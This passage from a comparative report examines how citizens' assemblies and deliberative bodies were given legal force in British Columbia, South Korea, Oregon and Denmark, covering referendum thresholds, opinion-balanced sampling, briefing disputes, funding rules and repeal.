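In Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels, politicians decide what to do with the citizens' conclusions after hearing them. With two temporary bodies, in British Columbia in 2004 and South Korea in 2017, the government had committed in advance to how it would respond. British Columbia put its commitment into a statute, while South Korea's was a promise by the president.

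### How British Columbia chose its assembly

The Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly whether to change how it elects its legislature. Politicians have a conflict of interest on this question because the voting system helps decide which of them win seats.

Staff recruited one man and one woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts. They wrote to 23,034 people on the voters' list, and 1,715 (7.4%) replied that they were interested, according to the technical report in *Making Every Vote Count* (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2004). Of these, 964 attended local meetings, where they heard what the work involved and had to confirm that they still wanted it. Fifty withdrew. Staff put the remaining names in envelopes and drew 158.

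The draw produced almost no Aboriginal members, so the chair, Jack Blaney, had the rules changed and added an Aboriginal man and an Aboriginal woman by lot. That made 160 members, plus Blaney, who could vote only to break a tie.

The lottery matched the population on sex and region but less well on age. People aged 56 to 70 made up 17% of adults but 28% of the assembly, while people over 70 made up 14% of adults but 6% of the assembly. Every district got two seats, which also gave people in small districts a better chance of selection. North Coast had 9,410 adult women and Penticton-Okanagan Valley had 24,990, so a woman in North Coast started with more than two and a half times the chance of a seat.

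The organisers did not balance the members' opinions on electoral reform. Someone willing to spend most of a year studying voting systems is probably less happy with the existing one than the average voter. Recruiting in several stages may have made this bias worse, but it also produced committed members, and only one of the 161 withdrew in 11 months.

Members studied voting systems from January 2004, held 50 public hearings in May and June, and deliberated from September to November. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend a version of the single transferable vote, which they called BC-STV. Under this system, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several legislators, and parties win seats roughly in proportion to their support.

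### A referendum with two tests

British Columbia's *Electoral Reform Referendum Act* (2004) became law on 20 May 2004, during the public hearings and four months before deliberation began. If the assembly recommended a different voting system, the province had to hold a referendum on that system alongside the May 2005 general election, and the government could not drop or weaken the proposal first. The Act did not require a referendum if the assembly preferred the existing system.

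The result would bind the government only if it met two conditions:

- At least 60% of valid votes across the province went the same way.
- More than half of the valid votes went that way in at least 48 of the 79 districts, which is just over 60% of them.

The government would then have had to introduce the necessary legislation in time for the May 2009 election, but it did not have to get it passed. Voters also elected a new legislature on the day of the referendum, and its majority could have repealed the Act.

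In the final count of the 17 May 2005 referendum, 57.69% voted yes, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts (Elections BC, *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform*, 2005). The proposal easily passed the district test but fell 2.31 percentage points short of the required 60% of the overall vote.

The Act only determined whether the result was binding. Although people usually say the proposal failed, the Act left the government free to introduce the new system after 57.69% voted in favour. The government chose to hold a second referendum instead.

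### The argument over 60%

Gordon Campbell's provincial government set the threshold. Under British Columbia's *Referendum Act* (1996), a simple majority is normally enough to bind the government, but the 2004 Act replaced that rule. The government bill, reproduced in the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2004 Legislative Session* (2004), contains the higher threshold. According to Blaney, the legislature approved the referendum's conditions unanimously.

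The main argument for a high threshold is that a voting system is too fundamental to change on a bare majority. The Fraser Institute's *Next year's referendum on electoral reform in B.C* (2017) makes this argument and notes that Ontario also required 60% in its 2007 referendum. The district test was presumably meant to stop voters around Vancouver from imposing a system on the rest of the province.

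On the other side, the threshold meant that supporters needed three votes for every two against them, a test the existing system had never had to pass. The governing party had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001 with just under 58% of the vote, and BC-STV lost with almost exactly the same figures. It is awkward for a government to treat 58% as a sweeping mandate for itself but too little for a reform, even if the comparison is a little unfair because voters can remove a government after four years and a voting system may last for generations.

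The second referendum, in 2009, gave defenders of the threshold some support. The legislature kept both 60% tests, and public money paid for campaigns on both sides. Only about 39% chose BC-STV, so support among the majority who had backed it four years earlier may have been weak. But the 2009 ballot presented the two systems side by side, and the citizens' assembly was no longer in the news, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

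For a third referendum in 2018, the province lowered the threshold to 50% plus one vote (George Heyman, *Legislation introduced to set terms for BC referendum on electoral system*). About 61% voted to keep the existing system. The 60% rule therefore made a difference only in 2005.

The gap between the assembly and the electorate matters at least as much as the threshold. About 95% of the members who voted supported BC-STV, compared with 58% of the public. The members had learned far more about voting systems than most voters could, which may explain much of the gap. But they had also volunteered, and the province, unlike the organisers in South Korea, did not record enough about participants' initial opinions to separate the effect of learning from that of self-selection.

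### How South Korea stopped the reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidential election in May 2017 after promising to stop work on two nuclear reactors near Busan, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The project was already almost 29% complete. His government then replaced the promise with a plan to let a public deliberation settle the matter, and halted construction in the meantime.

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company building the reactors, halted construction without a formal order from any minister. *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017), a chronology in a nuclear industry magazine, records that the industry ministry wrote to KHNP on 29 June and asked it to cooperate. KHNP's board voted on 14 July to suspend construction temporarily.

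Three days later the government issued Prime Minister's Directive No. 690, the legal basis for a nine-member Public Deliberation Committee. Such a directive is an instruction within the executive, so the National Assembly did not have to approve it. The committee's chair was Kim Ji-hyung, a former Supreme Court judge, and the other members were specialists in the social sciences and humanities, science and technology, survey statistics, and conflict management. The government invited objections to the candidates before appointing them. Kim (2017) pointed out in *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* that, under the directive, the committee ceased to exist on the day it announced its result.

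Opponents of the halt objected that no statute let the government stop a licensed project for reasons other than safety. They also argued that a temporary committee with no statutory basis should not settle long-term energy policy. The government answered the first objection by saying that KHNP had stopped the work itself. That may be formally correct, but the board of a state-owned company cannot easily refuse a ministry's request. A statute could have stated who may order a halt, for how long and who pays. Without one, all three had to be improvised.

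The second objection is weaker, because the committee could only make a recommendation. The president had promised to respect it, according to Aju Daily, but nobody could have enforced that promise in court. The committee was also slow to explain the participants' role. Officials had first spoken of a citizens' jury, but on 27 July the committee said it was running a deliberative poll. It then had to hold another briefing to clarify that it had not ruled out a conclusion for or against construction. By then the reactors had stood idle for almost two weeks.

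### Balancing the sample by opinion

The committee first surveyed 20,006 adults by telephone, selected at random within 160 groups defined by region, sex and age. About half of the people it reached completed the survey. The Public Deliberation Committee's *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017) records that 5,981 respondents were willing to take part in the deliberation.

The committee chose 500 of these volunteers, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. In the full survey, 36.6% wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop it and 35.8% were undecided, and the committee matched these proportions among the participants. This was the most useful part of the design because neither side could gain an initial advantage just by having supporters who were keener to attend. Of the 500, 478 came to the orientation on 16 September and 471 completed the process.

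The participants still seem to have been more engaged with the subject than the public was. When asked in the first survey about nuclear power in general, 16.8% of all respondents had no opinion, compared with 7.5% of the people who later took part.

The committee gave no extra places to people living near the site because it thought giving them more weight would damage confidence in the result. A national sample of 500 will contain hardly anyone from one rural district, so the people most exposed to the risks, and to the loss of local jobs and payments, had to make their case as witnesses.

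### The fight over the briefing book

Each side had an official delegation. The Korea Atomic Industrial Forum and the Korean Nuclear Society spoke for resuming construction, and a coalition of civic groups spoke for stopping it. Both delegations met the committee regularly, wrote their own material for the participants and checked each other's drafts.

The two sides first disagreed about the table of contents. The civic groups wanted to cover energy policy in Korea and abroad before turning to the reactors. The industry side wanted five questions, starting with whether nuclear power is economical. On 8 September both sides agreed to let the committee decide. Two days later the civic groups submitted a draft with more than 40% of the text rewritten, by the chronology's estimate. The committee refused it, and on 13 September the civic groups suspended their cooperation and accused the committee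 of bias.

The orientation was three days away, and a deliberation that one side had abandoned would have convinced few people. The committee gave way on most points, including the rewritten text. The industry side refused at first but agreed on 21 September, saying it did so for the sake of the process. Most of this account comes from the industry's magazine, so the civic groups might well describe their reasons differently.

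The committee mailed participants a 70-page book on 28 September. According to Participedia, the committee wrote two chapters of background and each side wrote one chapter of argument. Participants had about two weeks to read the book before the final weekend, far longer than many participants in Mongolia had in 2017. The Korean participants could also watch six online lectures.

The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), on the industry side, complained that it had challenged 19 items in the opponents' chapter of the book. The civic groups corrected two and added the society's objection as a note to five, and the other 12 went to participants unchanged. The complaint shows how weak the fact-checking was. Outside experts reviewed the drafts, but the committee could hardly impose corrections on the civic groups once they had threatened to leave.

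The two sides also disagreed about who could speak. At the civic groups' request, the committee asked the government to stop KHNP and state-funded research institutes from campaigning for the reactors. The delegation for resuming construction (2017) protested that the government was still free to promote its own policy of phasing out nuclear power. On 2 October the committee ruled that researchers from state-funded institutes could take part, because no law prevented it and participants needed expert information. The ruling was sensible, because most of the country's nuclear specialists work for bodies connected to the state or the industry, and excluding them would have left one side with few experts.

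### How opinions changed

Participants spent the weekend of 13 to 15 October together. The committee surveyed them four times in all, and three of the surveys asked about the reactors.

| Survey | Resume | Stop | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, by telephone, August and September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, at the start of the weekend | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, at the end of the weekend | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
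| Fourth, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | |

Kim and the government both stressed that the lead for resuming had grown from 9 points to 19. Much of that growth came from undecided people, who split 55 to 45 for resuming. Among people with an opinion in the first survey, 57% already favoured resuming, so the final 59.5% was a small increase. Only 7.5% of participants switched sides, 5.3% towards resuming and 2.2% towards stopping.

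The small total shift conceals larger movements by age. The next table leaves out undecided people to make the surveys easier to compare.

| Age | For resuming, first survey | For resuming, final choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 to 29 | 38.2% | 56.8% |
| 30 to 39 | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| 40 to 49 | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| 50 to 59 | 68.8% | 60.5% |
| 60 and over | 85.1% | 77.5% |

Kim said that support for resuming had risen in every age group, which is true of the raw percentages. Among people with an opinion, however, support fell in the two oldest groups, and the young and the old moved closer together. Each group had only about 70 to 110 members, so the individual figures are rough, but one would hope to see this pattern if people were listening to arguments they had not heard before.

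On average, participants answered 2.8 of eight factual questions correctly before receiving the material, 4.8 at the start of the weekend and 6.0 at the end. Supporters of stopping scored slightly higher than supporters of resuming. Before anyone knew the outcome, 93.2% said they would respect it even if they disagreed.

*Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim 2018) argues that the last speeches distorted some of the answers. The final survey included open questions about what the government should do after either decision, and many participants asked for help for local residents. The briefing material had barely mentioned this, but a speaker for the civic groups had described the residents' hardships shortly before the survey. The explanation is plausible, but Kim and Yim have no earlier answers to compare with these. Any such effect was too small to win the vote for the speaker's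 side, which lost by 19 points.

### A close result

On 11 October, two days before the weekend, the committee announced how it would use the survey results. If the gap between the two sides exceeded the margin of error, the committee would recommend what the majority wanted. Otherwise, it would weigh other evidence, such as how opinions had changed between surveys and how they related to the participants' other answers.

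So a close result would have had no fixed consequence. The committee's nine members would have interpreted it, and the losing side could have blamed them. The committee also published the rule after it had the results of the first survey, which showed a clear lead for resuming. There is no evidence that this influenced the rule, but publishing it before the results came in would have removed the suspicion.

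The rule was also ambiguous about the margin. The committee calculated it as 3.6 points either way, smaller than the 4.5 points for a simple random sample of 471, probably because it had balanced the participants by their initial opinions. This margin applies to each side's share. The margin on the gap between the two sides is twice as large, about 7 points, because each point one side gains is a point the other loses. Kim nevertheless compared the 19-point gap with 3.6. By that standard, 52% to 48% would have been a clear result, but the usual statistical test would have required about 53.6% for the winner. The choice of margin did not affect this result, but a statute that refers only to "the margin of error" would invite a lawsuit after a close vote.

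### The answer to another question

In July the organisers and both delegations agreed to limit the deliberation to the two reactors. The industry side again demanded this limit in August. But the surveys also asked whether South Korea should reduce, maintain or expand nuclear power. Kim explained that the committee could not avoid the subject because the industry's case for the reactors rested on the future of nuclear power as a whole.

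In the final survey, 53.2% wanted less nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at its existing level and 9.7% wanted more. The committee therefore recommended reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power as well as resuming construction. The two answers are compatible, and 32.2% of those who supported the reactors also wanted a reduction. But with a margin of error of 3.6 points, the true share in favour of reduction could be slightly below half.

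Moon's cabinet accepted both recommendations on 24 October. It confirmed the phase-out at the same meeting, according to *신고리 5·6호기 건설 재개 방침과 에너지전환(탈원전) 로드맵 확정* (2017). It cancelled six planned reactors and refused to extend the lives of older ones, which would cut the number in operation from 24 in 2017 to 14 in 2038. The government had lost on the question it asked, but participants had also supported its wider policy of reducing nuclear power, a question the organisers had agreed to leave out. They had not voted on any of these specific measures.

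The committee did make good use of other extra questions, on what should happen if construction resumed and what should happen if it stopped. These let participants attach something like conditions to their answer. The most popular measures if construction resumed were stricter safety standards, more investment in renewable energy and a quick solution for spent fuel. In their own words, 74 participants asked for action on corruption and more openness in the industry. The cabinet promised measures on all of these subjects, including reinforcing every reactor by June 2018 to withstand a magnitude 7.0 earthquake.

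### Yes or no to a large project

Both governments kept their commitments, although in South Korea this meant abandoning a campaign promise. That was perhaps easier than it seems, because Moon had already stepped back from the promise by calling the deliberation, and the result gave the government a respectable way to avoid an expensive cancellation. The delegation for resuming construction (2017) also accepted the outcome, which was in its favor.

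*Why deliberative polling?*, an opinion article in Korea JoongAng Daily, argues for putting the decision about the reactors to the public because experts who decided alone would have to apply somebody's values. The survey partly supports this. Nearly all participants on both sides rated safety as important, but supporters of resuming construction gave more weight to a stable energy supply and the economy. Facts about accident risks cannot settle how much weight each deserves.

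A threshold is harder to choose for a project already under construction than it was in British Columbia, where a vote below 60% left the existing voting system in place. In South Korea, 59.5% supported resuming construction. If the law had required 60% to resume, the reactors would have stayed half-built, but if it had required 60% to cancel, work would have resumed even if 59% had wanted to cancel. Each rule treats a different outcome as the status quo, and the government had made it unclear which one that was by halting the work first. A halt on AI development would raise the same problem.

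Waiting was also expensive, though much less so than cancelling. A Korean newspaper editorial put the loss from the suspension at 100 billion won, roughly 90 million US dollars. The cabinet announced no total, but said that KHNP would compensate contractors for their costs during the halt, with the amount to be negotiated. The committee's first questionnaire put the cost of permanent cancellation at 2.8 trillion won, 28 times the editorial's figure. A three-month pause was a reasonable way to settle a dispute of that size. The committee's deadline made the cost of the pause fairly predictable, but it also left little time to sort out the briefing book.

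The verdict on the two reactors lasted, but the broader one did not. The committee had hoped in its report that policies adopted after a public deliberation would survive a change of government, but Yoon Suk Yeol, who became president in 2022, abandoned the phase-out. The country's latest electricity plan includes two new large reactors. In January 2026 an energy official said the ministry would decide whether to build them after analysing public opinion surveys, Asia Business Daily reported. These were ordinary polls, and about 70% of respondents wanted construction to go ahead as planned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

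Deliberation has continued in other fields. In April 2026 a committee under the National Assembly presented the results of a citizens' deliberation on climate policy, and its chairman said he hoped legislators would reflect them in law, according to Bizhankook. The ministry did not have to convene citizens for the new reactors, because Directive No. 690 had dealt only with Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and the committee it created had dissolved more than eight years earlier.

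## Oregon and Denmark: bodies created by statute that lost their public funding

South Korea's committee on the reactors was meant to be temporary. Oregon and Denmark created permanent bodies by law, but neither law guaranteed their funding. Oregon's legislature relied on donors to pay for its citizen panels from the start. Denmark's parliament had funded a technology board under a permanent law since 1995, but in November 2011 all its parties agreed to end the grant, and seven months later they repealed the law.

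### How an Oregon panel works

Voters in the US state of Oregon can propose laws by petition and decide on them at a general election. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel of randomly selected voters studies one of these measures and writes a statement about it for the voters' pamphlet, the state's official guide to the ballot. In 2009 the legislature approved a trial for the 2010 election. It made the review permanent with *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* (2011), whose preamble calls the trial statements "valuable to Oregon voters" without citing evidence. Unlike Ostbelgien's decree, the bill did not have unanimous support. The House passed it by 36 votes to 22 and the Senate by 22 to 8, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*.

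The act puts an 11-member state commission in charge of the reviews. The commission picks one or more measures to review, taking into account their effect on public finances, whether they amend the state constitution and how much money the commission has for reviews. For each measure it convenes a separate panel of 18 to 24 voters. It must try to balance the panel by place of residence, party, voting history and age, in that order of priority, and it may also consider gender and ethnicity.

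A panel normally meets for five consecutive days, and its members receive daily pay based on the average wage. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time at public hearings unless most panelists decide otherwise. The measure's sponsors name two people to argue for it, and the commission names two to argue against it. The panel can then file several statements of up to 250 words each:

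- The case for the measure.
- The case against it.
- Key findings in impartial language, with an optional count of how many panelists agreed.
- Further policy considerations, which need the support of three quarters of the panel.

If the panelists all support or all oppose the measure, they can note that nobody took the other side. The advocates may comment on the drafts, but the panel decides whether to change anything.

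The secretary of state must print any statement the panel files, separate it from the campaigners' arguments and add a notice that it is not the state's official position. No politician can reject or reword the panel's conclusions, which go directly to voters. The panel has no further power. Voters can ignore the statement, and the measure appears on the ballot with its wording unchanged whether or not a panel has studied it.

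### A duty that depends on donations

Oregon's legislature offered the new commission very little public money. It allowed a state department to spend up to $75,000 on setting up the commission, which had to repay the money, without interest, once it had enough donations. The act also "continuously" appropriates the commission's fund to the commission, which lets the commission spend what is in the fund but does not require the legislature to put anything in. For the first two years, the legislature capped spending from the fund at $1, presumably as a placeholder until donations arrived.

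The commission may accept money from almost any public or private source, but not from political committees or the treasuries of companies and unions. It must publish the name of anyone who gives more than $100 in a year. These rules protect the panels' impartiality, but they exclude many of the organisations with the strongest interest in ballot measures and the most money to spend on them. Donors may still attach conditions that are consistent with the commission's duties, so someone who offered to pay for the review of one measure could arguably influence which measures get a panel.

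At least four months before each general election, the commission must determine whether it has enough money for all its work, including printing the statements in the state's pamphlet. If it does not, it may not hold any reviews for that election.

This rule makes the duty to convene panels almost impossible to enforce. The act requires the commission to select at least one measure and convene a panel, but forbids it to convene one when the fund is short. A voter might normally ask a court to order a state agency to do what the law requires. In a shortfall, the voter could challenge the commission's calculation of the money available, but could not make the legislature provide more.

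A long gap in the reviews could also leave the commission without most of its members. Under the 2011 text, eight of its 11 members are former moderators and panelists. After each election, the moderators and some of the panelists from the latest reviews meet to evaluate the process and appoint new commissioners from among themselves. If no panel has met, nobody can make these appointments. Terms last four years, so two elections in a row without a review could leave all eight seats vacant, unless members stay on after their terms end or a later amendment provides another way to fill the seats.

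The commission still exists in law. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, part of the official state code, lists the sections on the commission, its panels and their statements. Counsel Stack's *§ 250.137 — Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* (2026) describes it as a semi-independent state agency with 11 members, and Counsel Stack's *§ 250.149 — Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* (2026) still contains the funding test. But these sections don't show that panels are meeting. The commission could find its funds too low before every election, which would stop the reviews indefinitely without legislators voting to end them.

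### What Danish law required

Denmark's first technology board was a temporary statutory body dating from 1986, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. The board held consensus conferences, in which a panel of lay people questions experts and writes a joint report. In the debate on a permanent successor (Folketinget, *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 105*, 1995), the Social Democrat Poul Andersen called these conferences a success but said that parliament's close control of the board through a committee had not worked well.

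The act of June 1995 gave the new Danish Board of Technology more freedom. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that later repealed the act, reprints it in full. The Board had to follow technological developments, assess their consequences for society and individuals, and pass its results to parliament, other decision-makers and the public to encourage public debate. A governing body of 11 people set its work programme. Parliament and the government could suggest topics but not impose them. The minister for research appointed all 11 members, but trade unions, employers, local authorities and other organisations nominated seven of them, and members of parliament could not serve.

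The act was less demanding about public deliberation. It left the choice of methods to the Board but required an emphasis on those that involved the public directly. It did not set a minimum number of consensus conferences or require a lottery. The Board had to report on its activities to parliament every year, but parliament did not have to debate the Board's advice, reply to it or wait for it before passing a law on technology.

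The act left the Board's grant to the annual budget and set no minimum. In 2011 the grant was 10.5 million kroner, roughly 2 million US dollars.

### An agreement among all the parties

On 15 November 2011, all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed on how to divide a reserve of research money for 2012. They increased the reserve by 300 million kroner and paid for about 3.5% of the increase by cancelling the Board's grant. The repeal bill followed in February 2012, and its explanatory notes describe it as carrying out this agreement. By the time the law took effect in June, the only money left for the Board in the budget was 4.5 million kroner for winding up its work.

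Three days after the agreement, the heads of similar bodies elsewhere in Europe wrote to the speaker that the Board had a leading role in their field (EPTA 2011). The public consultation on the bill drew 111 responses. One supported abolition, and 100 pointed to the need for someone to continue the Board's work, according to Folketinget's *Beretning om Fonden Teknologirådet* (2014). About half of those 100 came from abroad.

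In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), Parliament's research committee also praised the Board's work as independent, impartial and innovative, but recommended passing the repeal bill unchanged. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), the minister, Morten Østergaard, told the committee that the decision was a matter of priorities and not a criticism of the Board.

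That explanation is credible, but it is not reassuring for other bodies of this kind, because it means a body can lose its grant without failing or making enemies. The Board's grant was a small item in a large package, and the parties had agreed to end it before they debated a bill about the Board.

### What the successor can and cannot do

To keep operating, the Board proposed in January 2012 to become a private foundation that would earn its income and spend any surplus on its public purpose. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Aktstykke nr. 65* (2012), the government asked parliament for 300,000 kroner in founding capital and up to 3 million more to cover expected losses in the first two years.

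The foundation can do nearly all the kinds of work the Board did, including assessing technologies, organising citizen deliberation and advising parliament, but without the Board's public funding or legal mandate. Østergaard (2012), in *Svar på L 79*, wrote that it could work for parliament if parliament asked and paid. He ruled out a fixed state grant because abolishing the Board was meant to free money for research.

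| | Board under the 1995 act | Foundation since 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Its own statute | Private statutes under the general law on foundations |
| Regular state grant | 10.5 million kroner in 2011 | None |
| Who decides the topics | The Board | Largely the funders and clients |
| Advice to parliament | Part of its legal mandate | On request and for payment |

In September 2012 the research committee set out a temporary arrangement under which parliamentary committees could apply to parliament for money to hire the foundation for particular projects. In a note that parliament published in 2014, two members from opposite ends of the political spectrum, Jens Henrik Thulesen Dahl and Per Clausen, explained why the arrangement had not worked. Parliament had no fund to which committees could apply, the committees' own budgets were too small, and there was no procedure for commissioning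 such a project. Members of parliament from across the spectrum were still happy to sign letters supporting the foundation's applications for money from elsewhere.

By then the foundation's turnover was 9.5 million kroner, compared with just over 20 million for the old Board. Most of it came from European Union projects, which followed the priorities of EU research programmes and were often of little direct use to Danish politicians. So when the organisation lost the grant, it also lost much of its power to set the agenda. Thulesen Dahl and Clausen proposed a rolling three-year agreement between parliament, the government and the foundation. The committee passed their ideas on but took care not to commit the government to anything.

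The foundation has done well as a business. It merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and became Democracy X in 2024. According to companydata.dk, it has 55 employees and revenue of 33.7 million kroner. That revenue is more than the Board had, even after adjusting for inflation. But EPTA's *Denmark* records that the foundation has been only an associate member of EPTA since 2017. Full membership requires a relationship with parliament and a funded programme of technology assessment. The staff kept their expertise in public deliberation after the law ended, but no public body in Denmark now has a legal duty to use it.

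### What would have protected them

A guaranteed minimum budget like that of Michigan's redistricting commission would have helped Oregon, even if an ordinary statute had set it. Oregon's panels now run only when somebody finds the money. With a guaranteed budget, the legislature would have to vote to stop them, and opponents would have to argue for that in public.

The same guarantee of a minimum budget would probably not have saved the Danish Board, because Parliament repealed the whole act. Requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal would not have helped either, because all the parties agreed to the repeal. Agreement among the parties also protects Ostbelgien's dialogue, but parties can quickly turn against a body when they want its money for something else. A constitutional guarantee would have been harder to remove, but few countries would write a body with a grant of 2 million dollars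 a year into their constitution.

A rule continuing the grant until a separate repeal law took effect would have been a more modest protection for Denmark. The consultation responses would then have arrived while the money was still in the budget. The parties might well have gone ahead anyway, but they would first have had to consider the Board's merits.

Neither law gave anyone outside the body a court-enforceable right to a deliberation. Oregon could have let the sponsors of a measure, or a set number of voters, demand a panel and sue the state if none met. Denmark could have let a minority in parliament order a consensus conference. Such a right would need guaranteed funding, since a court order to convene a panel achieves little if nobody can pay for one.

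Both bodies were also easier to defund because no decision depended on them. Oregon's measures go to the ballot without a review, and Denmark's parliament could pass laws on technology without consulting the Board, so politicians could cut the funding without losing anything they needed. If a measure could not go to a vote until a panel had reviewed it, its supporters would have a strong reason to make sure the panel was funded, and its opponents would have an equally strong reason to block that funding. A law that requires deliberation before a decision therefore has to keep the panel's budget out of both sides' control.

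## What the laws have in common and where they differ

Lack of money ended Denmark's board and left Oregon's panels dependent on donors, but these laws have other weak points too. In the table, "yes" means support for the change or project under discussion. For an assembly, it means a recommendation to act.

| Case | Legal instrument | Who can repeal it | What triggers the body | Who sets the question | Who controls the briefing | Effect of a yes | Effect of a no | Funding | What happened |
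| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mongolia | Two statutes | Parliament | A constitutional amendment; some local projects | Parliament, with a council it appoints | The same council | Parliament must take the matter up | None stated | State budget | Polls in 2017 and 2023, none reported in 2022 |
| Ostbelgien | Decree | Regional parliament | Five assemblies per term | Citizens' Council, except at least one topic per term | Citizens' Council | Public debate and a reasoned reply | Same reply; no power to block | Annual, no minimum | Eight assemblies since 2020 |
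| Paris | City council resolution | City council | No timetable | Assembly and mayor's executive | Mainly the city | Council votes on the text | No power to block | City budget | Two resolutions adopted; no fourth cohort announced |
| Brussels | Parliament's rules | Regional parliament | Parliament's decision | Parliament | Mainly parliament | Committee's politicians vote; parliament reports back | Politicians may adopt the text anyway | Public | No new committee since 2024 |
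| British Columbia | Statute on the referendum | Legislature | One-off | Government | Assembly's staff | Referendum | Existing system stays | Public | 57.69% voted yes; 60% needed |
| South Korea | Prime minister's directive | Government | One-off | Government | A committee and both sides | President's promise to comply | Same promise | Public | Reactors resumed |
| Oregon | Statute | Legislature | A ballot measure, if funds allow | The measure's sponsors | Commission, with equal time for both sides | Statement printed for voters | Same | Donations | Law survives; panels depend on donors |
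| Denmark | Statute | Parliament | The Board's own choice | The Board | The Board | Report to parliament, no duty to reply | Same | Annual, no minimum | Grant cancelled in 2011, law repealed in 2012 |

An ordinary majority could end any of these arrangements, and in South Korea the government could do so alone. Michigan's redistricting commission has constitutional protection and makes the final decision itself, but it barely qualifies as a mini-public.

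### Advice that few politicians have to answer

None of the eight bodies could make a final decision, and only the two Belgian ones have a right to a debate and a reasoned reply. Mongolia's parliament must take up a change that participants supported, but need not explain what it does next. The procedure law published by the Parliament of Mongolia does require parliament to tell citizens how it used their comments on a draft amendment, but this requirement does not mention poll results.

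British Columbia and Oregon went further by sending the result directly to voters instead of to politicians. Mongolian law also gives the whole electorate more power than a sample of it. Once voters approve an amendment in a referendum, parliament may not change it and the Constitutional Court may not review it. Legislators seem more willing to be bound by the whole electorate than by a few hundred people chosen by lot.

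A political promise can have as much effect as a law, but it is easier to keep when it covers only one question. South Korea's president promised to follow the citizens' answer on whether to resume building two reactors, and did. President Emmanuel Macron promised to adopt the proposals of a French climate assembly unfiltered, but the authorities carried out very few of the 150, according to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026). Anyone could check whether work on the reactors had resumed, but a government with 150 proposals can adopt some, weaken others and dispute how many it has carried out.

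### When the answer is no

Mongolia's law most clearly specifies what happens after a yes but not after a no. Parliament introduced the single presidential term in 2019 despite the poll's result. Oregon treats both answers alike, because the state prints the panel's statement whatever it contains. An assembly in Belgium or Paris can recommend against a plan, but politicians may still go ahead with it.

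British Columbia's Act also imposed no duty if the answer was no, but this did no harm because the existing voting system would have stayed in place. A rule on what happens after a refusal is most necessary when the people seeking approval could otherwise act without getting it, as Mongolia's parliament could.

In Mongolia, anyone who proposes a constitutional amendment must attach an explanation proving that the bill complies with the principles in the procedure law, and the article on those principles includes the deliberative poll. This requirement might have given the poll more force, but the law makes nobody responsible for rejecting a bill with an inadequate explanation. The president may veto an amendment only for conflicting with the constitution.

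### Who chooses the question

Politicians chose the question in Mongolia, Brussels, British Columbia and South Korea, and shared the choice in Paris. They did not control it in Oregon or Denmark, and in Ostbelgien they have taken back only part of that control. The expectation that whoever convenes the body keeps control of its agenda therefore holds in roughly half the cases.

In Ostbelgien, Oregon and Denmark, people outside parliament could choose the subject, but no politician had to accept the conclusions. The governments of British Columbia and South Korea committed in advance to a particular response, and both had set a narrow question. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but politicians have an obvious reason to behave this way, since accepting an answer in advance is safer if they have chosen the question.

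Control of the briefing is a little more widely shared. South Korea let the opposing sides write their own chapters of the briefing, and Oregon gives them equal time, but Mongolia left the briefing to parliament's appointees. Odonkhuu blames the briefing and the questions for persuading participants in the 2017 poll to support a state with five branches of power instead of three, an idea that was unfamiliar in Mongolian politics until parliament put it on the agenda. But the same participants turned against a second chamber of parliament, which was also unfamiliar, so control of the agenda and briefing did not guarantee the result.

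The European Union's citizens' panels, which have no formal legal basis (Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies, 2026), face a harsher version of this criticism. Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart observed panels on technology policy, including artificial intelligence, and described them as "citizenwashing", a way to make EU policymaking look more legitimate (summarised in Fiket, Allegretti and Pudar Drasko, *Towards an Innovative Democracy*, 2026).

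### How politicians avoid the duty

Politicians in these cases never admitted that the law required a deliberation and then refused to hold it. The French bioethics rule failed because it did not cover bills introduced by members of parliament. Mongolia's parliament created a special procedure in 2022, and officials read the results of both polls selectively. In Oregon, a shortage of donations is enough to suspend the duty to hold a deliberation.

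Inaction may be at least as common. Brussels and Wallonia have started no new deliberative committees since 2024, Swissinfo reports. Earlier committees in Brussels covered subjects including 5G, homelessness and urban noise, according to Mehr Demokratie's *'A strong signal to the citizens'*. Julien Vrydagh, a political scientist at Hasselt University, told Swissinfo that right-wing parties, now the largest force in both regions, find the process too expensive. The Brussels parliament breaks no rule by not starting new committees. Paris may also be losing its assembly through inaction.

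Officials can also comply in form only. Italy held legally required public debates on major infrastructure projects between 2021 and 2023. The duty was similar, although these debates were not mini-publics. Stefania Ravazzi found that project designers became better at explaining their plans, but the debates turned into an administrative procedure (her study is also summarised by Fiket and colleagues).

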